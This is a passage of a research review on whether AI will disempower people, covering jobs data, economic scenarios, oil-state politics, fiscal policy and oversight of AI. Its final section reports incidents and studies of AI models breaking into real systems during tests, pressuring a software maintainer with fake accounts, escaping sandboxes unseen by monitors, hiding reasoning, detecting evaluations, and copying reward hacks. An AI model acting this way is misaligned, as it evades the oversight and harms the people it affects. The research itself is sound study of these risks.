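In October 2026, Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Together, these studies make it very unlikely that AI replaced workers on a large scale before mid-2026. They are much less informative about whether AI is closing off entry-level jobs. The evidence there leans towards some effect, but its size is uncertain. In a November speech covered by Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr similarly saw "relatively little displacement" so far, but signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

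### Why adoption figures don't measure replacement

By late 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup's November report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

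These surveys count different things, and a company counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or a thousand agents run its warehouse. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, cites Census data from late 2025 in which 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. But these firms used AI for only a few tasks, and only some of the time, so the paper assumes that companies use AI for about 10% of the work it could help with.

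Employees' use of AI can also fall as AI replaces them. If all 40 of the freight company's dispatchers consult an AI every day, a survey of employees will show 100% adoption among dispatchers, though none has lost a job. Once the AI has replaced them, the survey will have no dispatchers left to count. High use by employees is therefore partly a sign that they still have jobs.

Studies inside companies can show in more detail how work has changed. An MIT working group on generative AI and the future of work reported in April 2026 on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. According to EconoTimes, workers in the cases it examined spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. The finding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what jobs will become, but it doesn't show how many of those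 jobs there will be, because the same change could occur at a company with four supervising dispatchers or one with 40.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and his co-authors model what could happen between 2026 and 2030 by dividing the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, that either people or machines can do. In the model, AI can affect only tasks in what they call cognitive occupations. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of American workers. AI cannot affect the tasks of builders, electricians or care assistants.

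The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14% of tasks and that people use it for those tasks 10% of the time, so AI is involved in about 1.4% of all tasks. This low share is one reason current data show so little effect. The scenarios start from the same point and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
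| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks AI is involved in | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

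The labour share starts at 60%, a conventional round figure for the whole economy, so the 45% it reaches in the extreme case isn't directly comparable with the official 53.0%. The fall of 15 points in about four years matters more. The business measure has taken more than 60 years to fall 13 points.

In the extreme case, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but workers get 45% of it instead of 60%. Their total income therefore hardly changes (45% of 132 is about 59, compared with 60 out of 100 without AI), and nearly the whole gain goes to owners. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower than without AI, while the average wage in other occupations is 34% higher, because people who can do those jobs have become relatively scarce. According to the paper, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive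 workers' lost income.

Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from how fast AI spreads and improves, but how much it disrupts work also matters. In the modest case, AI does half of its work alongside a person, and every two automated tasks create one new task for people, about the ratio from 1987 to 2017. In the extreme case, AI does 90% of its work alone and creates no new human tasks, and displaced workers find it much harder to change occupation. If AI spreads only as fast as in the substantial case but is as disruptive as in the extreme one, and the economy is slow to add capital, GDP still rises by 7%, but total labour income falls by about 4% of GDP.

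More of the gain from AI reaches workers when companies can easily build more machines and data centres, because people doing the remaining tasks have more equipment to work with. In the extreme case, the average wage is 30% higher than without AI if capital expands without limit at a constant return, but 9% lower if the supply of capital responds slowly.

Unemployment could stay low even if AI greatly reduced wages. In the extreme case, if wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6%, but their wages would be 42% lower than they would have been without AI.

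The scenarios aren't forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so the big pay rise for builders and care assistants depends on robots not taking those jobs. It also leaves out falls in consumer spending that could make unemployment worse. Even in the extreme case, 70% of tasks involve no AI, so a general strike would still be devastating. The model therefore describes a possible transition to the world pessimists fear, not that world itself.

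### Why work can look secure until the end

Suppose a customer pays $300 for a freight shipment plan, which takes a dispatcher ten steps of an hour each. Her work brings in $30 an hour. If AI does five of the steps at almost no cost, she can finish a plan in five hours, and her work brings in $60 an hour. If AI does nine steps, her work brings in $300 an hour. But once AI can also do the last step for $2, nobody has a reason to pay her more than $2 for the hour it takes her.

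The numbers are invented and depend on customers wanting enough extra plans to keep the price at $300. If they don't, the company will need fewer dispatchers well before the last step. If they do, automation makes the dispatcher more valuable at every step except the last, so someone who studied her pay after the ninth step would conclude that AI had been very good for dispatchers.

Current data have the same limitation. Strong employment among experienced workers could mean they will always be needed, or that AI hasn't yet learned the bottleneck tasks in their jobs. History doesn't help much because, as Trammell points out, nothing has yet been fully automated across its supply chain. Korinek and colleagues say none of their three scenarios can be ruled out, even over the next few years.

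This also makes the pessimists' case hard to test. If rising wages don't count against it, a weak job market for 23-year-olds shouldn't count for much in its favour. Young workers have had bad years before, and companies might be waiting to see which skills they will need.

### What would change the picture

Some observations would favour the pessimists much more than a further rise in adoption would:

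- The gap spreads from young workers to experienced ones, and companies start dismissing people as well as hiring fewer.
- An important product appears whose whole supply chain pays almost nothing to workers. For American computers and electronics, capital's share would have to rise from about half to nearly all.
- Productivity grows very fast for several years, but displaced workers don't find new kinds of work.

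Other observations would favour the people who expect paid work to last. The most useful would be a job for which customers keep paying people a decent wage for several years after AI can do it as well and more cheaply. That would support Ozimek and Imas's claim about demand for human service in a way that the jobs of today's waiters and pianists can't. A stable labour share would also be much stronger evidence during a productivity boom than at ordinary growth rates. And if companies began hiring young people again while AI kept improving, the current gap would look like a period of adjustment.

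For Narayanan and Kapoor, the key measure is how many people it takes to supervise a given amount of work. If a freight company goes from 40 dispatchers to four and stays at four, supervision is lasting work, though for far fewer people. If one person can later supervise dispatch for ten companies, supervision was only a stage on the way to full automation.

Restrepo and Barnett both allow for a very low labour share, so choosing between their accounts would require evidence on wages. If the share fell to 20% while ordinary workers could still buy more with their wages each year, Restrepo's account would look better than Barnett's.

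## Evidence on whether governments serve people they do not need

If wages no longer supported most people, their living standards would depend heavily on what their governments chose to do. Pessimists expect governments to share less power and spend less on schools and clinics once they no longer need people's taxes, work and military service.

No government has ever stopped needing its people entirely, so nobody can directly test whether governments serve people they do not need. But some governments have needed their people's taxes much less than others because they had oil to sell. Governments' need for soldiers and factory workers has also varied over time, and researchers have checked whether rights and taxes changed with that need.

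Most of this research measures democracy, not welfare, so it bears less on whether people would have enough to eat.

### What oil does to democracy

A rentier state lives mainly on resource income and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes states less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and checked whether its fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted its score five years later. He controlled for its earlier score, income per person, the size of its Muslim population and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

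He estimates that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports didn't. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more people and the money mostly goes to private producers.

Ross also tested three explanations. The first is that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely, which gives people less reason to demand a say. The second is that they can buy stronger security forces. The third, which is the closest to what pessimists fear from AI, is that an economy that grows by pumping oil may never develop a large workforce whose specialised skills would give it bargaining power against the elite.

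He found only modest support for each. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by just 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Industrial and service jobs were also mostly associated with democracy, but there was little evidence that oil had reduced the number of such jobs. He suggests that oil-rich governments may provide generous schools and hospitals to a public that remains politically weak, which would be a comfortable form of relative disempowerment.

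### Comparing countries with their own past

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil, and any of them could explain why it isn't a democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross had already reported, in a footnote, that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for all lasting differences between countries.

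In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil-reliant countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil did so faster. Comparing each oil state only with its own past can't show that difference.

The long time span also hides changes in how much oil countries produced and who got the money. No country produced $100 of oil per person a year until 1918. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

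From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often. The gap is fivefold if only larger producers are counted. Oil seems to have held back democracy only once governments, rather than foreign companies, were collecting the revenue.

That explanation fits the timing, but Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. Their estimates are also fairly small and depend on the year they choose for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984.

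Other researchers doubt that there is a worldwide effect. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. Ross's estimate shrinks by about 60% when he allows for the Arabian Peninsula, but it doesn't disappear. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, according to research by Thad Dunning described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*

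The narrower claim that oil helps dictators stay in power has more support. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that the curse exists but substantial evidence that a lot of oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, describe the findings for existing democracies as ambiguous. Some studies suggest that oil makes democratic governments more stable.

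### When the oil declines

If oil money lets rulers ignore their people, rulers should have to start listening again as the money runs out. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries. In the 22 countries where production peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points.

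The order of events fits the theory. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of GDP after a decade. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while repression didn't increase. But these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. For those that peaked after 1980, the gap had been widening until the peak and then only stopped widening.

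### Norway, Alaska and Guyana

Norway has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most secure democracies. Its parliament, courts and universal suffrage existed more than fifty years before companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) cites research suggesting that countries that had good institutions before they found oil are very unlikely to suffer politically from it.

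Norway was also already rich, which may matter as much. Ross estimated what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. Within five years, it would lose 0.93 points on the ten-point scale if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. But wealth can't be the whole explanation. Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana alongside Norway as a success, and Botswana was very poor when it became independent in 1966.

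Norway is good evidence that a democracy can take in a lot of oil money without neglecting its citizens. But it can't show what a democracy would do if it had no use for their work, because Norway has never stopped needing its people. Its fuel exports came to 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay high taxes.

Alaska is closer to a rentier state, because it has had no state income tax since 1980 and oil has long paid for much of its budget. Its voters created a permanent fund in 1976 to save part of the oil money. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, much like the citizen's dividend in the scenario AI 2040. Alaska has remained democratic, but it is part of the United States, a much larger democracy whose courts and army don't depend on Alaska's oil.

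Alaska's dividend is also less secure than the fund that pays it. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis in 2016, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. Anyone with no other income would have been in serious trouble.

Guyana was a democracy with weaker institutions when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. Oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue. After losing an election in 2020, the president took five months to concede. Swenson and Schmoll, who drew on 11 interviews with politicians, diplomats and other experts, blame the crisis on ethnic divisions, winner-takes-all politics and parties with little commitment to democracy. These problems predate the oil, and the crisis began before much of the money arrived. Oil therefore shouldn't be blamed for everything that goes wrong in an oil state,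 though it is too early to know how the money will affect Guyana.

### Armies, revolts and the vote

Governments needed ordinary men most when they fought mass wars, so these wars offer another way to test the claim. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that mass warfare did more than the spread of the vote to raise taxes on the rich. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that didn't mobilise for the First World War raised their rates much less.

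Scheve and Stasavage attribute these high taxes on the rich more to fairness than to bargaining power. People argued that if the state forced poor men to fight, it should also conscript the wealth of the rich. Citizens who aren't asked to fight can't make that argument. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that such high taxes will return, because modern armies no longer need millions of men.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote largely because they feared revolution. Elites could answer unrest by promising to share their wealth, but nobody had reason to trust the promise once the unrest ended. Extending the vote made it credible, because poorer people could then defend their share at every election. Industrial workers were well placed to organise unrest because they lived close together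 in cities. If this is right, people's influence came from their ability to threaten the state as well as from their usefulness to it, and AI that could replace soldiers and police would weaken both.

The same account explains how rights can outlast the pressure that produced them. Many British working men gained the vote in 1867, a year after riots in London's Hyde Park, and kept it after the unrest ended.

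The link between being needed and having rights has plenty of exceptions. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers and controlled them by violence. Women did much of the work in every economy long before they could vote. New Zealand gave them the vote in 1893 without a mass war, while Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Some groups have also gained rights with little economic leverage. Disabled Americans won a broad law against discrimination in 1990, although many of them had no job and so couldn't threaten to strike.

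These cases show that moral arguments and organised campaigns can work. But disabled campaigners could win over voters, workers and taxpayers whom politicians needed. If AI made nearly everyone unnecessary at once, few people with leverage would be left to win over.

### Federal taxes and debt when income moves to owners

A government would have to collect AI profits before it could live on them. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated how AI could affect the US federal budget over 30 years under current policies. They start from an official forecast that assumes only a small boost from AI and shows federal debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. They then add faster growth and vary who gets the extra income.

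| Who gets the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, in proportion to their income | 16% | 136% of GDP |
| Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 16% | 126% of GDP |
| Only owners in the richest fifth | 35% | 126% of GDP |
| Workers and owners in the richest fifth, with faster growth | 35% | 81% of GDP |

When only capital owners gain, the economy grows much more than in the second case, but debt ends up the same because the government taxes capital more lightly than work. Dynan and colleagues assume that the richest fifth pay 25.9% in federal tax on extra income when it comes from both work and capital, but 15% when it all comes from capital.

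Debt is still well below the official forecast. In these scenarios existing wages don't disappear, so the government keeps most of its old tax base and gains some new revenue. A shift of income to owners therefore needn't bankrupt the government. This is only partly reassuring, because pessimists worry about a government that can pay its bills without workers' taxes.

Public spending that grows more slowly than the economy also accounts for much of the improvement, including 30 of the 39 points by which debt falls in the first case. Social Security payments to people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices but not with productivity, so pensioners would fall behind workers without becoming poorer. Dynan and colleagues suspect that some of this saving would not happen, because Congress has usually kept much of its other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

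Higher taxes on capital would raise more money, though they would discourage some investment and push some of it abroad. A universal payment of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so 35% growth would add more than $10 trillion. That would be enough to fund the payment, but owners would have to give up about half of their gain.

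The public could also own part of the companies, either through a national fund or through accounts in each citizen's name. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but Dynan and colleagues expect that giving away the public's stake would be harder. Companies also have more ways to reduce their taxes than to pay the public less than their other shareholders.

How much influence people got from the fund would depend on its design. If ministers managed it, they would also control the votes attached to its shares. Some people would lose their stake by selling early or investing badly if they had full control of their own accounts.

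Like Peter Barnett, Dynan and colleagues worry that governments that wait for proof could lose some of their options. One option is to pass a law in advance that requires the government to start buying stocks if capital's share of income rises above a set level.

### Whether AI would make governments more short-sighted

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives a reason to doubt that governments would plan ahead. It argues that AI systems that choose information to hold attention would push leaders towards visible crises. Money and skilled staff would move from prevention to emergencies, until agencies could no longer plan for the long term. Meanwhile, AI systems would keep applying the values people had given them years earlier.

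In the paper's simulation, people's capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Formal ways to challenge decisions and guaranteed attention for important problems extend this to 25–35 years. These estimates come from the model's assumptions, not data about any real government, so they are weak evidence about timing. AI could make policy less short-sighted by giving governments better forecasts.

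But the argument fits spending on people particularly well. A new school costs money now and may take 20 years to pay off in better workers and higher tax revenue. If a government doesn't expect to need those workers, it has one less reason to protect the school's funding in the next emergency. The paper proposes constitutional protection for long-term budgets. Alaska's experience suggests this can work, but only for the money the constitution covers.

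### How far AI would resemble oil

Oil revenue can pay for a police force, but even the richest oil state still needs people to work as police, soldiers, clerks and engineers. Andersen and colleagues describe how rulers spend heavily to keep their armies loyal. AI could eventually do these jobs as well as generate the revenue to pay for them. The history of oil states may therefore make the future look safer than it is.

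The Gulf states also complicate the pessimists' claim. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but have almost no political rights. The governments treat citizens far better, although they need citizens' work much less. Shared identity and the rulers' need for loyalty may both be part of the reason. If the need for loyalty is the main reason, AI police would weaken citizens' protection too, because rulers would depend less on their loyalty.

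In other respects, the comparison with oil may be too pessimistic. Oil money often goes straight to the government, whereas AI profits would go first to companies unless the state owned them. A country could then avoid the rentier state's problem but end up with a few extremely powerful owners. The idea of an intelligence curse covers both possibilities, but the research on oil mostly concerns governments that control the money.

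Many countries that use AI heavily, including the United States, are established democracies, and there is little evidence that oil has destroyed such democracies. The research moderately supports the claim that authoritarian rulers share power more slowly when they don't need people's taxes. There is much less support for the claim that governments take back rights people already have, or let them go hungry.

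Oil production also declines eventually, which has forced some rulers to depend on their people again. Income from AI has no comparable peak, so people who lost their influence couldn't count on their government needing their taxes again.

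## Evidence on whether people keep control of what they delegate

A government funded by AI profits, a shareholder in an automated company and a citizen with a personal AI adviser would all still have to get their AI to do what they wanted. Owners can stay in charge, and a handover can be safe, only if people keep control of the systems that act for them. People already delegate a lot to AI, which provides some direct evidence on whether they keep control, though nearly all of it comes from systems they could still do without.

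Someone controls a delegate to the extent that she can do four things:

- see what it does
- understand its work well enough to tell good from bad
- correct it, so that the correction lasts
- replace it, at a cost she can bear.

The freight company could do all four while its 40 dispatchers approved every plan. By the end of the story, the manager could still see the plans and had the legal right to change them, but she couldn't tell whether they were good and had no staff to hand the work back to. A legal right to overrule AI is therefore only part of control.

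### Seeing what AI does

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well people can oversee AI. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AI agents produce far more text than anyone could read, so developers commonly have one AI review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works.

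People can take a long time to notice a problem even when they have good records. In security tests that an outside company built for Anthropic, Claude models were supposed to attack only simulated computers, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. In four cases they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three of the cases in July 2026. It missed the fourth, from January, which came to light in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this found no other cases as serious.

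In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded that oversight largely worked for current systems but relied on properties that might not last. By December, AISI had evidence that several of these properties were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

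AI has needed to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes how this has changed. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could manage only problems that would take such a student 6 minutes.

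Newer models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated models' difficulty with this as reassuring. Newer models still have difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words, and AISI gave no figures on how often models leave things out without being told to.

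AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, whose developer AISI didn't name, succeeded in 32% of its attempts, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring still helps, then, but it catches a smaller share of simple escapes than it used to.

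Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence if the AI suspects it is being tested. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test.

### Understanding what AI says

People may not realise when a chatbot's answers lead them astray, even though they can read every word. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic when the paper came out. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

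They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Suppose someone wants to comment on a plan to clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a comment that doesn't say what she thinks.

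Transcripts rarely show what people value, so the study mainly measures the potential for each kind of distortion. It also looks for signs that distortion happened, such as a user saying she regrets sending a message the AI wrote.

| What could be distorted | A severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs it happened, share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
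| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI to judge right and wrong | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Milder problems are more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

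To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. Newer models may have contributed, but more vulnerable people might also have started leaving ratings, or users might have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

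Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Approval was above average even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but it was much lower when they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, probably because many of them had expressed regret. The higher approval fits the part of Davidson's pessimistic story in which people prefer AI that flatters them.

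The study has no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so it can't show how many users would have believed the same things anyway. It covers only one company's chatbot, and because it can't follow users from one conversation to the next, it misses regret that comes later. An AI model did the rating, although more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

This study counts lost skills as disempowerment only if people need them to judge or act for themselves. Someone who could no longer write a contract without AI might still have accurate beliefs about the contract. The results are therefore little evidence of whether people could replace the AI they use.

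### Correcting agents at work

Software developers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, so they are a good group to watch for signs of declining oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and with agents that customers built on its models.

New users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between instructions), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems, which is close to the control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. However, the freight company passed through a similar stage when its dispatchers reviewed only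 the unusual plans.

Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per hour of work fall. If an agent works in one-minute turns and its user interrupts 5% of them, she steps in about once every 20 minutes. If the turns grow to ten minutes and she interrupts 9% of them, she steps in about once every 110 minutes. Claude Code's typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

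Anthropic staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may therefore intervene less because the agent needs less help. On complex tasks, Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

For customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Involvement was lower for the most complicated work (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see any checks its customers make afterwards. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where developers can usually test the work and restore an earlier version if it fails. People may find it harder to supervise agents that give legal advice or run a warehouse.

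In a later study of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic also reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

Organisations have also corrected more serious failures. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

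AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume about two months after it first reported the incident. But a laboratory can stop work for two months much more easily than a power company.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

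Correcting one agent may not be enough if others have already learned from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. They could submit honest code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

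When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Team members also cheated without an example to copy, with 33% doing so in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a statement in their instructions that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When that statement was included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members when it was left out. This is a small version of the problem Christiano described, in which a measurable goal displaces the one people care about.

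Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record still went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached only 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem, so the cheating didn't always last.

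Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Many of the most striking results, including those from the networks, come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

The experiments support the pessimists' claim that a group can drift into behaviour nobody wants without any member planning it. They are much weaker evidence that such drift would lead people to lose power. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test, which a supervisor who noticed the pattern could repair. Admitting that the test was faulty, without repairing it, cut copying from 86% to 44% in one model, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna.

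### Governments and the power to replace a system

A government has handed over a decision only if the decision takes effect without an official choosing to adopt it. By this standard, the best-known case looks largely symbolic. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions about government contracts. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with a person. Control would pass to Diella in practice if officials signed whatever it recommended.

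*Who's in Charge?* mentions that some members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to write speeches. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues kept their authority, since they had the text and could have rejected or amended it, but they didn't know they had delegated the writing to AI.

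Australia's Robodebt scheme is a real example of authority passing to a computer system, although it used a simple formula rather than modern AI. From 2016, the government's system took welfare recipients' yearly income from their tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and sent notices to anyone who seemed to have been overpaid. This gave wrong results for people with irregular work. Staff had previously checked cases by hand, and the number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

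Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful, but the scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded a court case. It eventually repaid or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts raised against more than 400,000 people.

Officials could have understood, corrected or replaced this system at any time. They did so only after people it had harmed went to court, so having control doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The case is also mildly encouraging, because courts and campaigners forced a change. But the system was a formula that a lawyer could explain in a paragraph, and the department could go back to checking cases by hand. Neither would be true of an AI system that had run a ministry for 20 years.

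### Why METR judged the current risk to be low

AI companies now use AI to help build its successors, so losing control of that work could affect everyone who relies on the resulting systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

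In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

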